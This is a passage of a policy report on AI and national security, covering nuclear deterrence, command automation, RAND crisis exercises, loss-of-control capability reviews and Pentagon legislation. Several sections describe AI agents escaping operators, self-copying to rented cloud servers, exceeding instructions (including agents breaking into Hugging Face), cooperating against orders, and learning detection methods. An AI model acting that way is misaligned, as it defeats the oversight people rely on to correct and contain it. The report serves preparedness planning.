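Mobile launchers are easier to find, and AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them. Army Technology mentions an American experiment in the 1980s that already aimed to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. Much depends on how often satellites can image the launchers, so Pimpale wants a large constellation of radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within about 11,300 square kilometres an hour after a satellite sees it, but within only about 79 square kilometres after five minutes. The real areas are smaller because launchers mostly keep to roads, but doubling a launcher's speed still makes the area about four times as large.

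Defenders can use cheap countermeasures such as netting, tunnels and decoys. Suppose 50 launchers operate among 450 decoys, and the attacker's software correctly flags 90 per cent of the launchers but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the decoys. It would flag 45 launchers and 90 decoys. If the attacker fired one warhead at each, two thirds of the warheads would hit decoys, and five launchers would survive.

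Missile defence could intercept the surviving missiles if it were good enough. It has to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them in less than half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale argues that AI will make interceptors cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so building more missiles always beats building more interceptors. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But he forecasts that AI could cut military costs by a factor of about ten, which would lower the interceptor's cost only to $1 million.

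Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold cut in costs is also incomplete. Research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all of that work at no cost, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. He also expects savings in components and production engineering, but those savings would have to be very large to achieve a tenfold cut.

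Missile defence would matter most in combination with a first strike. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of 300 missiles and its interceptors stopped 80 per cent of the remaining 15, three would get through. Winter-Levy says most academic theorists think that even a small number of surviving weapons deters an attack, whereas US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. No technical advance can settle that disagreement. A president would also have to risk those cities by relying on a system that nobody had tested against the real target. Lalwani doubts that any leader would simply accept an AI system's output as proof that it had located every Chinese weapon.

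Deterrence could therefore survive but become more dangerous. Pimpale and Winter-Levy both expect worried governments to enlarge their arsenals. These governments might also prepare to launch as soon as sensors report an attack, which would leave less time to recognise a false alarm.

A government would probably get years of warning of the largest projects Pimpale discusses, because a rival cannot hide tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Winter-Levy points out that the government might get no warning if a rival wrote better software to analyse the intelligence it already collects. A ministry could prepare for this by regularly using the best available AI to search for its own submarines and launchers.

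### Nuclear command and the pressure to automate

An attacker could try to block the order to fire nuclear weapons rather than target the weapons themselves. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could strike command posts especially quickly. However, some bunkers are about 700 metres underground and would survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten the command network, though it might only delay retaliation while other weapons hunt for launchers. Testing malicious software on the real network would also risk the victim mistaking the test for the start of a war.

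Even a completely successful attack on a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines each carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its forces could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

Arrangements like Perimeter make a disarming strike less attractive but increase the danger of an accident. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the debate over automating them further, including a 2019 suggestion by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that the United States might need an AI-based system to respond automatically, because new missiles leave so little time for a decision. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments which suggest that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because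 it reduces human control. A government that fears for its deterrent might therefore be tempted to automate it.

The argument against using AI to assess the risk of a nuclear attack is that it may be wrong. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. Moscow told its officers abroad to look for signs of preparation, and some sent alarming reports that they did not believe themselves. Even a far better program would have had to rely on those reports.

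In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear states are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. If he is right, better hiding places for missiles also reduce the pressure to automate. More worryingly, a country that mistakenly believes AI has exposed its submarines could automate before any rival can find them.

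In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the software that selects which warnings reach those people. A leader with ten minutes to decide whether to launch may have no way to check an AI system's warning that missiles are on their way.

### Four ways deterrence could fail

Generous and colleagues distinguish four ways powerful AI could defeat deterrence. One is a breakthrough that stops a country from retaliating and arrives before that country can modify its submarines or warheads. Evidence on detection and missile defence suggests that most such breakthroughs would also take an attacker years to build, with software the main exception.

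Deterrence also fails if nobody can tell who attacked. Satellites detect missile launches and scientists can trace nuclear material, so a nuclear attacker must expect the victim to identify it. Generous and colleagues fear that AI could help to create weapons that are much harder to trace, such as a biological agent that takes effect long after its release. They also fear that AI could flood investigators with false evidence. Suppose an aggressor would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation. If retaliation always follows identification, the attack is worthwhile only when the chance of identification is below 10 per cent, so even poor attribution would deter. But a government that wants near certainty before it uses nuclear weapons may not retaliate when it is only 60 per cent sure, so an aggressor may expect to escape retaliation.

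AI could also change how a crisis escalates. Generous and colleagues ask whether the United States would strike first if China were about to use a new AI-designed weapon against Taiwan, and whether a data centre that helps to run a war is a legitimate target. No government has given clear answers, so each could cross a line it didn't know existed. Generous and colleagues add that leaders may start fights more readily if they risk losing robots instead of soldiers. However, there is some evidence that losing a machine instead of people can calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

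The last case is an AI system outside human control that threats do not deter. Deterrence needs an opponent that understands a threat and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. An AI system with copies in several countries might have nothing that a government could threaten. Governments could still put pressure on the people and companies whose computers it used, or cut off its power and network connections, but they would have to find it first. The systems that have exceeded their instructions so far were far less powerful, and their operators could shut them down.

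Generous and colleagues want to prepare by studying such systems on a computer with no outside connections. They also want tighter secrecy, because developers train AI on published descriptions of the methods used to detect its misbehaviour. They compare this to giving an enemy one's war plans. However, keeping a detection method secret also prevents outside researchers from finding its faults.

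## What crisis exercises and capability reviews show about readiness

If an AI system escaped its operators, a government would need to know who was in charge, which computers it could legally switch off and whom to call in other capitals. Officials can work on these questions without agreeing how likely an escape is. Some researchers put officials through a simulated crisis and record what the officials lack. Others list the actions a government might have to take and rate each one against many scenarios.

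### RAND's Day After exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials who discuss how to respond to an invented crisis. In RAND's Day After AGI series, 10 to 16 people spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that players first hear a briefing on events 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, debate options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they decide again.

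Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with 13 to 14 people per run and more than 1,400 hours of players' time in total. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. Players learn of a huge cyber attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

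In the first turn, players could not settle on a response without knowing who had attacked, because a president can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was rogue AI agents, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks.

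Players said that, whoever was responsible, they would strengthen defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these no-regret responses, but isolating the wrong data centre could do serious harm, since it may also handle hospital records or payments. The players also asked for more analysis of the side effects of emergency measures.

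Players wanted three capabilities above all. First, they wanted to be able to analyse AI models and AI-run attacks quickly, which would help them attribute and counter attacks. Many pointed out that most of the necessary experts work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with those companies. Second, players wanted critical infrastructure that could survive such an attack, with backup systems and secure communications. Third, they wanted a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines.

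The discussions showed how much work that plan would take. Players did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. Many robots come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. An attacker might also disable a software off switch, so some players wanted physical switches built into the machines. Two groups discussed whether such switches would create new security problems or threaten civil rights.

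All four groups also wanted a back channel to Beijing for this kind of crisis, which the two governments have since announced. They agreed less on how to attack the rogue agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

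These results come from 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 had one official and nine junior analysts. RAND mostly invited people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so the participants probably took the threat more seriously than most officials would. Even a request made by all four groups is limited evidence, because if only half of all such groups would make it, all four would still do so about 6 per cent of the time.

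The researchers also deliberately emphasised loss of control when they wrote the scenario. Players who are told that rogue agents are everywhere will naturally ask for ways to fight them, so a ministry can't use those requests to judge how likely the threat is. The finding on attribution is stronger because the players' plans conflicted before they knew who or what was responsible. It also fits the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own agents.

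### Exercises with other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise about the race to AGI. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims that it has built AGI and asks for government support. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

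An exercise cannot settle that disagreement, because players bring their own assumptions to it. This one did show that both sides needed a quick way to check technical claims. If a company tells the president that it has built AGI, someone in government has to be able to test the system, and the government can train people to do that in advance.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely amplifies biological threats or transforms them, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their top request was early warning. Better surveillance for new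 diseases is useful whoever is right on these questions, and it would also detect a natural outbreak.

In exercises, European officials faced a different problem, a dangerous model that their own government had paid for. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, run by RAND Europe with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyber attacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

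The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They could not test the model themselves and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They had no survey of how exposed their power, water and government systems were, so they could not decide which to protect first. They also faced a political obstacle that an engineer listing technical capabilities would probably have missed. Moving against the developer would have meant admitting a failure of government and damaging a company the state had promoted as a national champion.

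Other RAND researchers make similar recommendations. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) calls for more wargames, more AI expertise in government and stronger infrastructure. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses five exercises to examine how companies and civil society could fill gaps that governments leave. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND designed most of the exercises and several of the same people worked on them.

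### The US Army and its suppliers

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 senior technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on cyber defence. According to Breaking Defense, a news site, the scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy used AI to attack continuously and adapt faster than human defenders could respond. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the executives had to suggest existing AI tools that could help and ways to protect a mix of old and new networks.

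Participants also discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents and which defensive tasks the Army could fully automate, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might accept less human involvement during a conflict than in peacetime. One proposal was a "risk continuum" policy that would specify when AI defenders may act alone. Setting these rules in advance would spare commanders from having to decide during an attack.

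The Army planned to follow the discussion with trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days, before formal procurement. That schedule fits the pace of AI much better than the usual budget cycle does. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told reporters that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

But the Army had asked which existing AI tools to use, and companies such as OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell those tools, so they had little reason to suggest disconnecting old systems or practising without computers. Eubank said he left with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product, which eases this concern a little. A trial against a skilled human team would be much better evidence than the executives' opinions.

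An earlier Army exercise, with about 15 chief executives in September 2025, led to a programme called Project ARIA. Part of its work is to build AI agents that automate the Pentagon's long budget cycle, which could shorten the paperwork but not the time Congress takes to vote.

Events in the second turn of RAND's exercises do not depend on what players chose in the first, so the exercises cannot show whether a choice would have worked. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a game in which the opponent could adapt. An AI agent played China against the US military's supply system and concentrated on the contractors that move military cargo. When the American side kept trying to defend a wide range of targets, the agent turned to undefended AI software that forecasts demand and routes shipments, and tried to corrupt the data the software relied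 on.

That is a useful warning for armed forces adopting AI in logistics. An AI opponent can also play many more games than a team of human experts. However, its moves show what a language model would do in China's position, and Chinese officers might choose differently.

### Rating capabilities against many scenarios

An exercise examines a single crisis in detail, so its lessons may not apply to others. Mengesha and colleagues developed a method to cover many crises at once and tried it in the summer of 2026. They began with four types of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI.

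For each type of crisis, the researchers chose three questions with two possible answers. For a cyber crisis, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers, and preferred more severe scenarios when several fitted. This makes it harder to fill the list with variations on one popular fear, though someone still has to choose the questions.

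One capability review defines a capability as a function that a government applies to a target, and lists 65 of them. For example, "contain" is a function, and containing computing power and containing AI models are two different capabilities. For each scenario, a rater marks yes or no for whether a capability is applicable (the crisis creates a need for it), deployable (a competent government could use it in time without special preparation) and necessary (there is no realistic substitute). The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity score, from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

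Suppose that at midnight on Sunday, an unreleased model copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. The developer notices at noon on Monday and alerts the government. By Wednesday, the copies are disrupting one country's payment system and renting computers abroad. The relevant capability is "contain", applied to computing power, which here means ordering the cloud company to cut off the machines.

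The rater looks for the earliest moment when the government needs the capability, knows that it should use the capability and can reach the target. At midnight the government knows nothing, so the assessment begins at noon on Monday. One company still has all the copies, so the rater scores effectiveness as 3. The rater doubts that the company would cut off a paying customer without an order and marks the capability as necessary. A hospital uses some of the same machines, so the rater scores side effects as 2.

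To judge whether the capability is deployable, the rater moves to Tuesday night, the last moment before the copies spread. An unprepared government probably could not find the right law, official and contact by then, so the answer is no, and the government would have to prepare in advance. The severity of the scenario is 1. Mengesha and colleagues offer five decision rules for turning such ratings into priorities:

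| Rule | What a capability needs | This example |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects no higher than 2 | Passes |
| Strict effectiveness | Effectiveness of 3, side effects no higher than 2 | Passes |
| Misuse-averse | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 | Fails |
| Minimax | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Passes |
| Existential insurance | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, severity of 3 | Fails |

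The minimax rule here gives priority to capabilities that have no substitute and does not calculate regret. Small changes in judgement affect the results. A rater who thinks the cloud company would act after a phone call would mark the capability as unnecessary, so it would fail the minimax rule. If some copies were already abroad on Monday, effectiveness might be 2, and the capability would fail the rule on strict effectiveness.

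In the pilot, the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and they treat the results as tentative. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could begin with coordination before it agrees on its attitude to risk. At little cost, it could name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check that it has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. The researchers cite work by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and the COVID pandemic, rather than before them.

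Coordination may rank high partly because it is a broad category, since almost any crisis requires a government to mobilise institutions. Under the strict effectiveness rule, mobilising institutions met the standard in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system did so in 32 per cent. A government that improves only its coordination could therefore assemble the right people quickly but have no means of stopping the system.

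The pilot also suggests that existing institutions would cope better with biological and cyber crises than with loss of control or concentration of power. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the gap between the capabilities each crisis would require and those a competent government could improvise. They put this gap at 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological crises and 36 per cent for cyber crises. This pattern is plausible because public health agencies and cyber units already exist, but the exact figures mean little with so few ratings.

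Britain's Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that the office first developed in 2023. It is not a statement of policy. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than people expected to a take-off with large economic effects. A defence ministry could use them to check, for example, whether a ten-year contract for one company's AI model would still make sense in each.

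The British scenarios describe whole worlds, not what a ministry must be able to do in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues tried to connect the two and judged that every crisis in their library could happen in at least two of the five worlds. But they counted weaker versions of a crisis as partial matches. Few of their crises fit the slowest world, which they call "Slow Burn", so a minister who expects slow progress could still reasonably dismiss most of the list.

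### Planning for loss of control

The most demanding scenario in the pilot involved loss of control and needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of making each one work, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of making all 12 work. At 98 per cent each, it would have a 78 per cent chance.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of these capabilities may effectively have none. If they are right, cheap, partial preparations would be much less useful against loss of control than against an ordinary cyber attack, because half a response would give far less than half the protection. But judging each capability as either necessary or unnecessary may exaggerate the problem. A government that shut down every copy of the AI on its own territory but could not reach those abroad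 would not end the crisis, but it might keep its hospitals and power stations running.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. In the second kind, a containment plan is useless, and only earlier measures that limit what the system can attack will help. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest in resilience immediately. In a real crisis, officials may not know for days which kind of incident they face, so they would probably have to attempt containment while preparing for it to fail.

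Researchers called for preparation well before AI agents began breaking into outside systems. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI emergency, including loss of control. They borrowed ideas from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing the exact nature or timing of a threat.

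*The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*, a related RAND paper by Benjamin Boudreaux, Michael Vermeer and colleagues, was published in October 2025. Boudreaux and Vermeer also helped produce the Robot Insurgency results, which appeared the same month. Mengesha and colleagues object that such work covers one kind of threat in depth and leaves out the rest. This objection matters less for steps that apply to several threats, such as cutting off rented computers.

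Mengesha and colleagues list questions that a government can answer as if any such scenario happened today: who would detect the escape, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need. A ministry that writes down its answers will soon find gaps. For instance, it may discover that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, or that no official can order a cloud company to act at a weekend.

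Prevention would reduce the chance of needing the plan. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend better protection for trained models and the methods behind them, and a stronger safety culture at AI companies. A defence ministry has limited influence over that culture, but it can require better security from companies that want its contracts.

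### From rehearsal to readiness

No government has yet handled an AI crisis as large as the ones in these exercises, so nobody knows whether the capabilities that players ask for would be enough. Disaster planners, however, have seen a crisis they rehearsed actually happen. In July 2004, American officials held an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which a powerful hurricane flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before officials had finished the plans that the exercise was meant to produce. The response failed badly, even though the exercise had used almost the right scenario.

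A good exercise does not by itself make a government ready. After each one, a ministry should record what it has changed, such as contracts signed or legal powers obtained, and how long each change took. It should also expect a real AI crisis to differ from the exercise scenario more than Hurricane Katrina did, because planners know less about AI crises than they knew about hurricanes and floods.

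Exercises could also provide better evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest giving some future groups a capability that earlier ones lacked, such as rapid attribution, to see how much it helps. RAND could assign groups at random and decide beforehand what counts as success. Suppose half of the groups without rapid attribution agree on a response in time, compared with 80 per cent of those with it. RAND would need about 40 groups of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would be a large study, but RAND has already run hundreds of these games.

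Such an experiment would still measure only how well people decide when they have good information. To find out whether a cloud company can cut off a machine within an hour, a ministry could rent a harmless test server, call the company without warning and time the response.

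## What governments and defence ministries have set up so far

In December 2025, the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. The order is Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. It is the closest any American law comes to requiring defence officials to prepare for the danger before anyone can say how likely it is. Most other bodies that deal with military AI, in Washington and elsewhere, are trying to put current models into use.

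### The committee on future AI

Section 1535 gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, chair it together. Other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and the officials responsible for research, intelligence, the budget and equipment purchases, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The members can change what the Pentagon buys, which most advisory panels cannot do. But the list leaves out the under secretary for policy, whose office oversees defence strategy, nuclear policy and contingency planning. The Secretary may add members, and the under secretary would be an obvious addition.

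The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI systems, including any that approach or reach AGI. It must forecast how AI will develop over several time horizons, and assess the direction of adversaries' AI work and whether they are pursuing AGI. It must study how advanced AI would affect military commanders, and write a strategy that covers people's ability to override the AI and what all this would cost. It must also propose defences against an adversary's advanced AI.

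Congress did not define AGI, although an earlier version of the bill did (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Without a definition, the committee is free to plan for narrower abilities such as hacking.

The committee's duties mostly concern AI that the Pentagon or adversaries use, and do not explicitly mention systems that nobody controls. About seven months after the act became law, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that fits neither category well. The committee could choose to read its duty to reduce risks broadly enough to cover such cases.

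In a letter to Hegseth dated 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested what the committee should study (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wrote that nobody knows whether AI will progress rapidly or slowly and that the department should prepare for several possibilities. His questions concern China. He asked how well the United States can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, and whether self-improvement could give one side a lasting lead. He also asked how China might sabotage American AI development and what would reveal a secret data centre, such as its power use or chip deliveries. Deterrence by threatened sabotage depends on the answers, as would any agreement to hold back. Banks requested a briefing within 60 days, but it is unclear whether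 he got one.

It is also unclear whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, report that as of 30 June no public material showed that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. Its status was still unclear in early December. The Pentagon does not have to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it neglected the task.

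The law requires only quarterly meetings and a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part made public. That could mean just three or four meetings before the report. Congress provided no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy members may delegate the work to subordinates, who write something acceptable and put off the difficult disagreements. Such a report might describe several possible futures without committing any official to act on them.

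The report will also come too late to affect the fiscal 2028 budget request, which is normally due in February. The fiscal 2029 request would follow a year later, and its money would become available in October 2028. The committee will have ended nine months earlier, when Section 1535 expires on 31 December 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before that money arrives. The Pentagon could still act quickly on anything that needs little money, such as a contingency plan for loss of control, or ask Congress for permission to move funds.

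### Rules for testing and protecting models

Section 1533 of the same act creates a team, led by the head of the Pentagon's AI office, to write a standard way of assessing models that the Pentagon uses or is thinking of buying. The team has until June 2027 to write the standard, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models, the military may adopt and replace several models before anyone applies the standard.

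A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research do not count. A hacking agent used by 40 specialists could therefore go unassessed, although it could do far more harm than an office assistant with a million users. Kraus adds that the assessments may put less weight on safety than the law suggests, given Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

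Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI systems that covers dangers such as disloyal insiders and corrupted training data, and the Pentagon must make its contractors follow it. Officials writing the framework must weigh better security against how much it would slow AI down. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

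These security provisions are useful with today's models and would be more useful if AI improved quickly. Good security is one of the few ways to stop China from stealing an advanced model or the methods used to train it. But guidance only works if companies follow it, and the law gives the Pentagon more influence over its own contractors than over the rest of the industry.

### The unfinished 2027 act

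Congress could add to these provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, but it had not passed the act by 3 December 2026. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill, partly over President Trump's military action against Iran and the bill's cost. The House approved its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

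Senate Majority Leader John Thune has prepared to attach the act to a bill that would keep the government open after 11 December, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). He thinks it can pass that way. Other lawmakers fear it could fail for the first time in decades, according to *So much to do, so little time* (Jewish Insider, 2026). Section 1535 would remain in force either way.

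The House version would create a programme to record and analyse faults and security weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI. If the programme also recorded agents that exceed their instructions, officials could see how often this happens in military use and would depend less on tests by AISI and the developers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version emphasises adoption more. It calls for a department-wide system for using AI agents and would let the Pentagon create a separate military command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

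An amendment drafted in June and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require the Pentagon to "prepare the Department for the national security implications of artificial general intelligence", with its AI office in charge. It is unclear whether the House adopted it. A permanent duty would outlast the steering committee, but it would fall to an office that mainly works to spread existing AI and has struggled to fill its posts.

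### The Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted, so the new name does not mean it has begun to plan for superintelligence. The office has become harder to follow from outside, as Vincent reports that its redesigned website names only Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions also listed other officials.

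In September, Stanley called slowing AI development "unilateral disarmament". According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before it.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June also favours adoption, giving Hegseth 120 days to revise purchasing rules so that users quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. But Basumallik and colleagues note that it also requires him to update the policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. The yearly review is a modest way to plan under uncertainty, because officials will have to reconsider the rules as AI changes, even if nobody predicted the changes.

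The office has been much better at spreading AI than at governing it. The Government Accountability Office reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. Military Times also reports that a council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff who organised it were busy with other tasks.

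GAO was examining responsible use, which includes testing systems and teaching people the systems' limits, rather than how well the Pentagon is preparing for AGI. Its findings still matter for Section 1533 because the same office leads the team that must write the assessment standard. They also show that a committee without its own staff can lapse when its organisers have more urgent work. This could happen to the steering committee too, although the law requires it to meet every three months, a protection the council lacked.

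The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising. In September, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly worried that agencies were putting faster adoption ahead of effective governance.

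### Cyber forces and cyber strategies

General Joshua Rudd commands both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations. In the spring of 2026 he set up a joint task force to find out how to run commercial AI models safely on the two agencies' most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a report by Politico. The immediate prompt was the arrival of models that find software flaws faster than the best human hackers. The task force deals with AI that already exists, but its work is urgent because Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within 6 to 24 months.

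Army Cyber Command is working out how whole units might use AI. Its Task Force Lexington has planned a cyber protection team, a unit that defends military networks, in which AI agents fill every role, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). This is also adoption of AI, but a trial could teach the Army something about future systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, an army that plans to use teams of agents needs to know when they might cooperate against orders.

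The Pentagon has also been working on a new cyber strategy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 2 September, in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, that officials had previewed a plan emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published the strategy, or whether it covers AI more capable than today's.

The White House published a separate national strategy in March, a seven-page document described in Help Net Security's *No more soft play, President Trump warns in new cyber strategy* (2026). In it, the White House promises to protect American data centres and modernise federal networks faster. The measures include post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attack by a quantum computer.

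That measure is an example of a government preparing for a capability without knowing when it will arrive. No publicly known quantum computer can break the encryption that governments rely on, and experts disagree about when one will. Governments are replacing the encryption anyway because the work takes years and an enemy can record messages now to read later. Planners for advanced AI have a harder job because nobody has a list of what it would defeat, whereas mathematicians know which codes a large quantum computer would break and have designed replacements.

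### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so the government cannot punish a company that breaks it.

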